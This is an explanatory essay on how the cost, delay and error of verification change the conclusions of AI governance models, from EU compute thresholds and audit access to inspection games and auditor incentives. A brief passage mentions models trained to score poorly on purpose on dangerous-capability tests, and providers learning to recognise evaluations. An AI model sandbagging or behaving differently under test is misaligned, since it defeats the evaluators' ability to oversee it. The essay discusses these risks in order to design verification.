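# How Verification and Auditing Costs Change the Conclusions of AI Governance Models

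## What AI rules ask a verifier to check, and what checking costs

AI governance is the set of laws, international agreements and company commitments that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Verification is the part of governance that uses evidence, rather than a party's own word, to establish whether that party has kept a rule or made a true claim. An audit is a form of verification in which an outside party examines a single developer, model or site.

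Much of the theory in this field comes from formal models, which are simplified descriptions of a regulator and a company, or of two states, used to work out who will keep the rules. These models often assume that everyone can see what everyone else does. In practice, verification costs money, takes time and sometimes gives the wrong answer, and the inspected party usually has secrets to protect. How much this matters depends on what the verifier has to check. The main candidates are the computing power used to build an AI model, access to AI models and chips, and developers' claims about safety.

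### Training compute

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To train it, a developer uses specialised chips to adjust the weights until the model makes fewer errors. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It depends on the number of chips, their speed, how long they run and how much of their capacity they use. For example, ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

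*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, and takes on extra safety duties.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives six reasons for basing AI rules on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, even though the worry is about what models can do. Compute rises with capability, and nobody can train a model without it. It is a number, so it leaves less room for interpretation than most measures of AI. Developers estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply to them. It is expensive at the frontier, so a high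 threshold spares universities and small firms. Outsiders can also check it afterwards, partly because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour.

Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. Improvements made after training can have the same effect as a five- to thirtyfold increase in compute. Some biology models may be dangerous even though they need very little compute.

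The industry also has no standard for which computation to count. Most published estimates cover only the final large training run, but the EU rule also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so a verifier in Europe needs records of several activities and perhaps from several sites. PPC Land, a trade news outlet, reports that EU guidelines accept estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error. A provider could therefore report 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith after using 1.1 × 10^25, and a verifier could not tell from the paperwork alone whether a model close to the threshold is above or below it.

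### Declared and undeclared compute

A developer that wants to break a compute rule can lie about the work it reports or leave work out of its reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, builds its whole framework on this distinction. It separates declared compute, meaning the chips and workloads that a party has reported to the verifier, from undeclared compute, which the party has hidden.

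To confirm a declaration, the verifier has to establish that the developer ran the training it describes and that this training complied with the rule. A developer might describe a smaller run than the one it carried out, or describe the run accurately and hope that nobody notices a missing approval.

Confirming that nothing large is undeclared is a different task, because the verifier has to show an absence. Undeclared work can run at a known data centre, on chips whose time the developer has not fully accounted for, or at a data centre the verifier does not know about. Even flawless declarations do not rule out either possibility, so the verifier also needs a full account of chip time at known sites and some way to search for unknown ones.

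Someone planning a violation will look for the route least likely to be discovered, so Baker and colleagues argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose a verifier has a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration and a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A competent cheat will choose the hidden data centre, so the verifier's chance of success is close to 20 per cent, and spending more on checking declarations will not improve it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to this rule of thumb. The least visible route may be too expensive to use, and a cheat may spread small violations over several routes.

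"Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Below that scale, verifiers would have to check small clusters and even consumer hardware, and sampling methods would struggle to distinguish a small violation from noise. Baker and colleagues concede that verifying only large-scale activity leaves a gap, since nobody has shown that a frontier model is dangerous only when deployed at scale.

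### User access and auditor access

User access is permission to use a model or to rent the chips that run one. Renting matters because a customer can train a model over the internet on chips in another country. When the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) announced a bill on the subject, it said that US export law did not explicitly cover this kind of remote access.

A government can also address this problem by attaching conditions to chip sales. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses such exports, agreed in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the buyer will run rigorous "know your customer" checks, which screen customers' identities to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips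 remotely. The application must also list remote users with a location or ultimate parent company in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer therefore does much of the daily checking, and if it rents out the chips, it is screening its own paying customers.

Auditor access, which is permission to inspect a model and its developer for an audit, is much more extensive. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through the interface that outside software uses or by other means, including the source code. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* specified that access may extend to the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do,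 which is sensible because a provider that can watch the tests could learn to recognise them.

An auditor given a model's weights has the product itself, while an ordinary user only receives answers to requests. The regulation therefore binds outside experts to confidentiality and requires the Commission to assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The Commission must also consider their independence, including any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

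### Safety claims

AI developers may say that a model will not help with a biological weapon, that a filter works, or that a team tested the system before release. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. They complained that companies had published many ethical principles but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. They proposed third-party auditing as a more reliable alternative to companies assessing themselves.

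The EU now has such a rule for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models with standardised protocols, document adversarial tests, and assess and reduce serious risks. A provider whose model is over the compute threshold may argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the European Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start fully enforcing these duties, including with fines.

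Claims about a model's capabilities are harder to verify than a count of operations. Two competent teams can test the same model by different methods and disagree, and there is no agreed standard for resolving the disagreement. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it is absent. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train the model to score well, or to score poorly on purpose if the test measures something dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using compute as an initial filter, then running the slower and more expensive capability tests on the models it catches.

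### What checking costs, and who pays

Verification has several kinds of cost, and they often fall on different parties.

| Kind of cost | Where it arises | Who may bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Inspectors, laboratory tests, customer screening, paperwork | The state or auditor that employs the inspectors; the developer that answers them; users, through prices |
| Computing overhead | Repeating part of a training run; putting test questions to a model | The developer, if its chips do the work; the auditor or state, if it needs its own cluster |
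| Delay | A model or a shipment waits for a result | The developer, and users waiting for the product |
| Security cost of transparency | Inspection exposes secrets unrelated to compliance | The developer, its home state, and users whose data the inspectors see |
| Errors | Missed violations and false alarms | The public or a rival state when a violation goes unnoticed; an honest developer and its users when an alarm is false |

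Official figures may cover only a small part of the cost of checking. For its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 100 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, plus a minimal amount for reporting laboratory results. The 28.3 hours are for filling in forms and don't include the testing that an independent US laboratory has to do before the chips are exported, or the buyer's work to screen customers and secure its site. The laboratory may test a representative sample of each batch, which saves money but could miss a chip that differs from the rest.

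The security cost of transparency is the harm a party suffers when an inspection reveals information unrelated to whether it kept the rule. This may be the hardest cost to estimate. Even enemies can tolerate some disclosures. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Model weights and training methods are more sensitive, because anyone who copies them gains much of what the owner paid for. One remedy is to run the verifier's tests inside a sealed computing system that releases only a short answer, such as pass or fail. This reduces the security cost but requires more money and computation, as well as hardware that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions.

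A verifier can err by missing a violation or by suspecting an honest party. The detection probability is the chance that the verifier finds a violation in time for a response to matter. Treating weaker signs as suspicious raises this probability, but it also implicates more honest parties. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification, through more intrusive inspection, to a temporary shutdown of computing clusters or a partial penalty. Each step burdens an innocent party more than the one before.

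### How a governance model reaches its conclusion

A governance model specifies the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. The analyst then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the model, a rule can hold if the players follow it in at least one equilibrium.

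Most cases depend on two conditions. The deterrence condition is met when cheating leaves a party no better off than complying, given the chance and consequences of being caught. The participation condition is met when joining a regime leaves a party at least as well off as staying outside, even after it pays for verification. States can refuse to sign a treaty, and are likely to if they suspect that only they will comply. Companies have less choice about domestic law, though they can move data centres to a country with looser rules.

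An invented example shows how easily free and perfect observation satisfies both. Two states consider a treaty that caps the size of training runs. If both respect the cap, each gets a payoff of 10. If both race, each gets 4. If one races in secret while the other respects the cap, the first gets 14 and the second gets 0. When neither can see what the other does, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does (14 rather than 10, or 4 rather than 0), so both race and end up with 4.

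Now suppose each state can see everything the other does, immediately and for free, and starts racing as soon as the other does. A state that cheats now gets 4 instead of 14, which is less than the 10 it gets by respecting the cap. Respecting the cap is therefore an equilibrium, and both states want to join the treaty because they would get only 4 without it. Racing is still an equilibrium too, because a state that is sure the other will race gains nothing by waiting. Even under these generous assumptions, the model shows only that the treaty can hold.

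The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about observation. If violations are detected in time only three times in ten, cheating is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 14 = 11 on average, and deterrence fails. Detecting five in ten would lower that to 9. But if inspection that good costs each state 7 in money and exposed secrets, membership is worth 3 and both would rather stay outside. The most this treaty can bear, its break-even verification cost, is 6. False alarms can also make the treaty collapse. If detection stays at five in ten and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest state, complying is worth 8.8 before inspection costs, slightly less than the 9 that a cheat can expect.

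### The regimes

Governments and companies can choose from several kinds of arrangement, and the two conditions affect each differently. Under domestic rules with inspection, a government uses inspectors and penalties to enforce laws on developers within its reach. In a voluntary scheme, developers promise to follow certain practices and can withdraw when keeping the promise becomes too burdensome. In a third-party audit, an outside examiner checks a developer's claims, either because the law requires it or because the developer invites it. Access controls restrict who may use a model or rent chips, and they rely heavily on providers knowing their customers. Under an agreement between states, each government limits AI work on its territory and wants evidence that the others are doing the same, but no higher authority can compel them.

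## General theory: how costly inspection changes deterrence and disclosure

Economists and game theorists studied costly checking for decades before governments began to regulate AI, in work on burglars, polluters, borrowers, and sellers who know more than their customers. Models of AI regulation and arms control share many elements with that work. In each of the four results below, one party wants to check something that another knows, and the conclusion changes when checking is costly.

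### Large fines in place of frequent inspection

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. He answered by adding up everything that crime costs and looking for the policy with the smallest total. In his notation the total loss is

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

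O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with O and with p, the probability that an offence ends in conviction. The last term is the cost of punishment to society, where f is the size of the punishment in money. For a fine, b is roughly zero, because other people receive what the offender pays. For prison, b is above one, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

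Becker models offenders as ordinary decision-makers who break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else.

If detection is free and the punishment is a fine, the state can catch every offender, and it should set the fine equal to the harm that one more offence would do. People will then offend only when they gain more than their victims lose. If every offence does more harm than the offender gains, the fine should be high enough to deter all offences.

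But detection costs money, and this changes which policy is best. Becker cites estimates that American police and courts spent about $500 on each reported major felony in 1965, and about $2,000 on each person they arrested. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average punishment, which is the probability of being punished, p, times the size of the punishment, f. If the state halves p and doubles f, the number of offences stays the same and the state spends less on catching people. It can keep doing this until p is close to zero and f is very large.

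Suppose a firm would gain $10 million from a violation. A $10 million fine is just enough to deter it if the state is certain to convict. A $100 million fine has the same effect with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, and a $1 billion fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance. If inspecting a firm costs $1 million, the expected inspection cost per firm falls from $1 million to $100,000 and then to $10,000 as inspections become rarer. On this argument, costly verification is hardly a problem.

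A court cannot collect more than the offender owns, and the law may set a lower limit. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with the first proof that the best fine for a risk-neutral offender equals the offender's entire wealth. If a firm owns only 40 and would gain 10 from a violation, the state must inspect it at least a quarter of the time to deter it. The state can no longer save money by raising the fine and inspecting less, so the cost of an inspection affects whether deterrence is worthwhile. Suppose the violation does 50 of harm, or 40 after subtracting the firm's gain, as Becker does. Inspecting a quarter of the time is then worthwhile only if an inspection costs less than 160. If the firm owned 20, the state would have to inspect half the time, and the break-even cost would be 80.

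The ceiling on penalties matters most when a violation is worth about as much as the firm itself. A start-up that expects to fail unless it breaks a rule has little to lose, so to deter it, the state would have to be almost certain of catching it.

Becker saw other limits to severe punishment. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. Society may also dislike a system that ruins one offender and lets ninety-nine identical ones go. Some offenders like taking risks, so they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker thought the American crime data of his time fitted this description, and for such people the best policy combines a real chance of conviction with a moderate penalty. He also expected better police technology to lead to lighter punishments, because a state that can catch people cheaply has less need for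 severe ones. Better technical tests should likewise lead to lighter penalties for breaking AI rules.

### The inspection game

In Becker's model, the state chooses a probability of detection, p, and commits to it. Real inspectors have their own budgets and priorities, and what they do depends on what they expect to find. An inspection game therefore treats the inspector as a player too. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s.

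The simplest version has one firm and one inspector, who choose at the same time. The firm gains g by violating. If the inspector catches it, the firm loses that gain and pays a fine F. An inspection costs the inspector k and, if the firm is violating, prevents harm H. With g = 10, F = 90 and H = 50, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm −90, inspector −k | Firm 10, inspector −50 |
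| Firm complies | Firm 0, inspector −k | Firm 0, inspector 0 |

If inspections are free, the inspector may as well inspect all the time, and the firm complies. But if inspections have any positive cost k, the inspector saves k by not inspecting a firm that is certain to comply. Without inspections, the firm violates, so the inspector resumes inspecting and the firm complies again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random with particular probabilities.

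Each side's probability has to leave the other with no reason to prefer one action. If the inspector inspects with probability q, a violation earns the firm (1 − q) × g − q × F on average, and compliance earns it zero. These are equal when

q = g / (g + F)

which is 10/100, or 10 per cent. If the firm violates with probability v, an inspection prevents v × H of harm on average and costs k. These are equal when

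v = k / H

When an inspection costs k = 1, the firm violates 2 per cent of the time, rising to 20 per cent at k = 10. At k = 50, an inspection costs as much as the harm it could prevent. Above that cost, the inspector stops inspecting and the firm always violates.

The fine does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. If the government raises F from 90 to 190, the inspection rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent and the firm violates as often as before. The public is slightly worse off because the inspector stops fewer violations. With k = 10, the expected harm rises from 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 to 0.2 × 0.95 × 50 = 9.5.

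Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used this result to attack deterrence theory, including Becker's. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of being caught that way, because the police respond to how many people speed. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating other people's behaviour as fixed the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. He showed that rewards for obeying the law fail for the same reason as heavier penalties. They make offending less attractive, so the police patrol less, and offending returns to its old level. He accepted that a heavier penalty may reduce offences until the police adjust.

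The result does not require perfectly rational players. Tsebelis argued that it also approximately holds when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, and when drivers and police simply move towards whatever has worked better for them so far. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993) he reached it again with two more models.

Two papers dispute Tsebelis's result. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings from studies done mainly in the UK, and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than incentives for obeying the law. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the game's payoffs are not independent of each other.

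Such links between payoffs can change the effect of a larger fine. Suppose the inspector in the example keeps the fine. Catching a violation is now worth H + F to the inspector, so the equilibrium rate of violations is k/(H + F). With k = 10, that is about 7 per cent when the fine is 90 and about 4 per cent when it is 190. The larger fine now reduces violations because it gives the inspector a stronger reason to inspect.

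Tsebelis's result therefore applies to an inspector who decides each time whether to inspect and gains nothing from the fine. An agency that moves its staff elsewhere whenever it stops finding violations is fairly close to this, but one legally required to carry out a set number of inspections is not.

### An inspector that can bind itself

The outcome changes greatly if the inspector can commit, meaning that it can bind itself in advance to a rate of inspection even when it expects to find nothing. Suppose the inspector announces that it will inspect 10.1 per cent of the time, and the firm believes it. A violation now earns the firm 0.899 × 10 − 0.101 × 90 = −0.1 on average, so the firm complies. The inspector pays about k/10 on average.

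Without commitment, the inspector's expected loss is k whether or not it inspects. An inspection costs k, and not inspecting leads to expected harm of (k/H) × H, which is also k. At k = 10, commitment cuts the inspector's loss from 10 to about 1 and violations from 20 per cent to none. The firm's average payoff is zero in both cases, so commitment leaves it no worse off.

Inspection also remains worthwhile at a much higher cost. If the inspector has to inspect only a tenth of the time to prevent harm of 50, inspecting is worthwhile until each inspection costs 500, instead of 50. Larger fines also become useful again. With a fine of 190, the inspector can commit to a rate just above 5 per cent and still deter every violation, as Becker would have predicted. Much of the disagreement between Becker and Tsebelis depends on whether the inspector can commit to an inspection rate.

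*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves the point for a general game of this kind, extending an observation Michael Maschler made in 1966. In the proof, the inspector commits to exactly the equilibrium rate, here 10 per cent, and the firm complies even though it is indifferent between complying and violating. If the firm did anything else, the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make compliance strictly better. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows more generally that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the same game without commitment. In an inspection game, the inspector is the obvious player to commit, since a firm cannot openly announce that it plans to break the law.

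A promise to inspect is hard to make believable. If the policy works, every inspection finds an honest firm, and whoever controls the budget will ask why the agency keeps paying for inspections. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds the firm can verify, to decide whether an inspection takes place. A law that fixes the number of inspections and their funding would be a more conventional way to do something similar.

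Even an inspector that can commit may run out of inspections. Von Stengel's main model gives the inspector a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side knows how many remain. With two months, one visit, and a fine nine times the gain (as in the running example), the inspector should use the visit in the first month with a probability of one in eleven. If it does, the firm knows there will be no visit in the second month and violates safely. If it doesn't, the firm knows the inspector will come in the second month and complies. With commitment, the firm never violates while a visit remains, but it violates as soon as the last one has been used.

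Inspections that the firm cannot observe would avoid this problem. If the inspector tossed a coin to choose the month, the firm would face a 50 per cent chance of inspection in either month, far more than the 10 per cent needed to deter it. Remote checks may therefore be worth more than site visits, even when both are equally good at finding violations.

### Inspections that make mistakes

In the models so far, every inspection of a guilty firm finds the violation. Rothenstein and Zamir drop this assumption in a model of a plant operator who may dispose of waste illegally. The inspector's test is unreliable because of measurement errors and conditions such as temperature and season.

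In the running example, let d be the chance that an inspection finds an existing violation. The detection probability is then q × d, which has to reach g/(g + F), or 10 per cent, to deter the firm. If inspections find half of all violations, the inspector has to inspect 20 per cent of the time, and commitment costs twice as much. Without commitment, an inspection prevents only half as much harm on average, so the firm violates twice as often. At k = 10, the rate of violations rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

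If d, the chance that an inspection finds a violation, is below 10 per cent, the firm does better by violating even under constant inspection, so a larger inspection budget would not help. Deterring the firm requires either a better test or a larger fine. With a fine of 190, for example, inspections need to find only one violation in twenty.

False alarms make deterrence harder too, as they did in the treaty example. Suppose that an inspection wrongly accuses an honest firm with probability a, and that the firm then pays the full fine. To deter violations, the inspector now needs a rate of at least

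q = g / (d × (g + F) − a × F)

With d at 50 per cent and no false alarms, the required inspection rate is 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of inspections of honest firms produce false alarms, the required rate rises to about 24 per cent. If more than about 44 per cent do, no inspection rate is enough.

Becker's remedy of higher fines and fewer inspections leaves honest firms slightly worse off here. With a false-alarm rate of one in ten and a fine of 90, an honest firm expects to lose about 2.2 in undeserved fines. If the government raises the fine to 900, the inspector can cut its inspection rate to less than 3 per cent, but an honest firm's expected loss rises to about 2.5. The larger fine saves the inspector money but makes the participation condition harder to meet.

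### Checking only some reports

A verifier often begins with a report and must decide whether to believe it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses this problem for people who want to share financial risks. Each person knows their own income, and others can learn it only by paying a verification cost. Townsend wanted to explain why real contracts are so simple when, in economic theory, payments could depend on every circumstance that might affect the parties.

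If verification is free, an investor can check a borrower's accounts every time, so the contract can tie payments to outcomes in almost any way. If verification is costly, the investor will want to accept some reports without checking. Those reports must all require the same payment, because the borrower would otherwise always choose the one with the lowest payment. The result is a contract much like ordinary debt. If the borrower makes a fixed payment, the investor does not check. If the borrower reports that it cannot pay, the investor checks, as in a bankruptcy.

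A borrower's project produces either 100 or 20, with equal probability. The borrower sees the result, and the investor must receive 40 on average after paying for any checks. The investor never needs to check a report of 100, because the borrower gains nothing by overstating the result. The investor must check some reports of 20, because a borrower with 100 would like to hand over 20 and keep the rest.

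If checks are free, the investor checks every low report. It collects 60 after a good result and 20 after a bad one, which averages 40. If a check costs 16 and the investor still checks every low report, it has to collect 76 after a good result to cover the expense.

The investor can do better by checking at random. If it checks 62.5 per cent of low reports and takes everything from a borrower who has lied, it needs only 70 after a good result. A borrower who has 100 and reports honestly keeps 30. One who lies keeps 80 if the investor does not check and nothing if it does, which averages 37.5 per cent of 80, or 30. The borrower therefore gains nothing by lying, and the investor pays for fewer checks.

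Random checking works because the investor does not need to check every low report to deter lying. When the investor did check every one, an honest borrower with 100 kept 24 and a liar kept nothing, so the investor could check less often without making lies attractive. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that random audits are also better when the party making the report dislikes risk. They also found that the auditor should reward a party whose report proves to be true, which makes honesty more attractive and eases the burden of the audit.

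Some projects remain impossible even with random checking. In this example the break-even cost is 40 per check, with or without randomisation. At that cost the investor has to check every low report and take all the proceeds of a good one, which leaves the borrower with nothing. At any higher cost the investor cannot recover the 40 it invested, and the project does not go ahead.

Random checks also require the investor to commit to carrying them out. When the contract works, every report is honest, so the investor would rather not spend 16 to confirm it. But a borrower who expects the investor to skip the check will lie. The lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* describe a model that deals with this by treating enforcement as a choice made after the event. When the parties cannot fully commit to the original contract, simple debt is best even if random checks are possible,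 because it gives them fewer reasons to renegotiate.

The same reasoning applies to reports of training compute. A developer has little reason to exaggerate, since passing the EU's threshold brings extra duties, so a verifier can concentrate on reports below the threshold. The chance that a check exposes a lie has to be high enough to deter lying anywhere in that range, because every report below the threshold spares the developer the same duties. If the verifier checked only reports just below the threshold, where honest mistakes are most likely, a dishonest developer would report a much smaller number.

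### Proof, silence and the cost of disclosure

A verifier may also rely on the other party to offer evidence. A seller can prove that a product is good in the hope of a better price, and a developer can likewise offer evidence that a model is safe. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that if proof is free, nearly everyone will disclose what they know.

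Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller knows the quality, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. The seller can prove the true quality or stay silent, but cannot fake the proof. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5, so sellers with a quality above 0.5 would prove it. Buyers would then know that silent sellers were below 0.5 and would offer them only 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would prove their quality too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, and buyers assume that any silent seller has the lowest possible quality.

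Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of proof to models of disclosure. In Verrecchia's model, a manager who discloses information bears a "proprietary cost", such as the damage when competitors learn something useful. This is close to the security cost an AI developer faces when it opens its systems to an auditor.

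With a cost, unravelling stops partway. Call the cost c, and suppose that sellers below some quality t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so that is what buyers pay them. A seller exactly at t must be indifferent between proving its quality, which leaves it with t − c, and staying silent, which brings t/2. Setting these equal gives

t = 2c

Every seller with a quality below 2c therefore stays silent.

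| Cost of proof, c | Share of sellers who stay silent | Price of a silent seller's product | Average spending on proof per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No silent sellers | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

When the cost of proof, c, reaches 0.5, no seller gains by disclosing. Even a seller with a perfect product would receive 1 and pay 0.5 to prove its quality, leaving 0.5, which is no more than it would receive by staying silent. If the best product were worth $10 million more than the worst, a proof costing $5 million would be enough to stop all disclosure.

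Buyers can learn much less from silence when proof is costly, because a silent seller is not necessarily the worst in the market. When proof costs c = 0.1, sellers with qualities of 0.02 and 0.18 both stay silent and both receive 0.1. The better seller receives 0.08 less than its quality is worth, but it would lose 0.1 by proving its quality.

Total spending on proof is a poor guide to how many sellers disclose. As the cost of each proof increases, total spending rises at first, then falls once most sellers stop offering proof. Spending is the same at a cost of 0.1 as at 0.4, although four times as many sellers disclose at 0.1.

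Jovanovic concluded that sellers may disclose more than is good for society. In his model, every product is sold whether or not the seller proves its quality, so the proof only changes who receives the money. Excessive disclosure is less likely in the case of safety, where evidence can stop people from using something dangerous and so has a value beyond its effect on the price.

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, found that if some sellers have no evidence, some of those with bad news stay silent even when proof is free, because buyers can't tell the two groups apart. Similarly, a developer that has never tested a model for a dangerous capability can truthfully say that it has no results, and outsiders may be unable to distinguish it from one that is withholding its results.

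### Break-even costs

The four results stop holding at different inspection costs. In the inspection game without commitment, violations increase steadily as inspections become more expensive, so much of the benefit is lost before the cost reaches the inspector's break-even point. In other cases, full deterrence or financing remains possible up to the cost limit, although the verifier or the borrower pays more as the cost rises. Disclosure declines gradually with rising costs and eventually stops.

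| Result | Fragile assumption | Break-even cost in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Large fines can replace frequent inspection | The state can always raise the fine | 160 per inspection, for a firm with assets of 40 |
| Inspection deters violations, without commitment | The inspector keeps inspecting when it expects compliance | 50 per inspection, or 25 if inspections find only half of violations |
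| Inspection deters violations, with commitment | The firm believes the announced rate | 500 per inspection, or 250 if inspections find only half of violations |
| A contract can depend on what the borrower earned | The investor can see the result without paying | 40 per check |
| Sellers disclose and silence means bad news | Proof costs nothing | Half the difference in value between the best and worst products |

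## Models of domestic AI regulation with paid auditors

The inspection game has one firm and one inspector. But AI developers also have rivals, and a developer that skips safety work may reach the market first. The government may also leave inspections to private auditors, who will do them well only if that is profitable. Several recent models include both competition and private auditors, and most of their conclusions depend on how the auditors are paid.

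### The race between developers

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) adds auditors to a race model that Han and colleagues set out in 2020. In the basic race, firms compete to bring a new AI capability to market. A safe firm takes precautions at a small cost. An unsafe firm skips them and works s times as fast, but with probability r a disaster destroys everything it would have gained.

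In Bova's main example, unsafe firms work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The prize is worth 100 per unit of time at the safe speed, and precautions cost 1. Two safe firms have an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 − 1 = 49. An unsafe firm facing a safe one wins sooner, which makes the prize worth 150. It has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping the prize, so it expects 60. Two unsafe firms expect 30 each. A firm earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both choose to be unsafe and expect 30 instead of 49.

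The cost of precautions barely affects this result. Even if precautions were free, a safe firm facing another safe firm would expect a payoff of 50, less than the 60 it could get by racing. A subsidy for safety work would therefore change little unless it also made up for the lost time.

The race is not always harmful in the model. Bova measures the benefit to society by adding up the firms' payoffs. Leaving aside the small cost of precautions, society prefers safe firms when

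r > 1 − 1/s

Firms copy competitors that earn more, and over time they tend towards the choice that does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They settle on safety only when

r > 1 − 1/(3s)

Bova prints both inequalities in the opposite direction, but the payoffs and the paper's own example require the direction used here. At a speed advantage of 1.5, society prefers safety once the risk exceeds 33 per cent, but firms choose it only above 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the "dilemma zone", and a regulator could do some good there.

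### Auditors who lose money by working well

Bova's model of this market has 50 auditors and 50 developers, and each developer must use an auditor. A good auditor invests in staff and tools, catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, and then forces it to work at half the safe speed. A poor auditor catches nobody. Bova assumes that, given the cost of technical audits, good auditing makes a net loss of 1 and poor auditing breaks even. These figures are not measurements of what real evaluators earn.

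Developers see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. The table below gives a developer's expected payoff in the main example. It includes the speed advantage an unsafe firm has over a safe one, which is missing from one entry in Bova's own table.

| Firm's choice | With a poor auditor | With a good auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 60 | 44 |
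| Safe, against an unsafe rival | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 30 | 25 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by working safely under a good auditor and by racing under a poor one. Developers therefore learn a conditional strategy, choosing between the two according to the auditor's quality.

In this model, the government wants to pay for good auditing but can't tell good auditors from poor ones. Paying every auditor the same amount gives them no reason to audit well, because poor auditing still costs 1 less. The government could instead pay a bounty for each unsafe firm an auditor catches, which Bova calls an adversarial incentive. Or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from any that miss a violation, which he calls a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following.

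| How developers behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Paid unless it misses a violation: good auditor | Paid unless it misses a violation: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under good auditors | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Paying auditors a bounty for catching misbehaving developers fails because developers behave well when the auditor is good. The auditor then catches nobody and loses its investment, so it cuts its spending, and developers go back to racing. In Bova's simulations, almost all auditors end up doing poor-quality work, and developers act as if there were no audits.

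The bounty in this example is also too small. Even if every developer were unsafe, a good auditor would collect 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, less than the 1 it spends, so the bounty would have to exceed 1.67 to attract anyone. Bova argues that a larger bounty would still fail. Under his assumptions this is correct, because conditional developers leave a good auditor with nothing to collect at any bounty.

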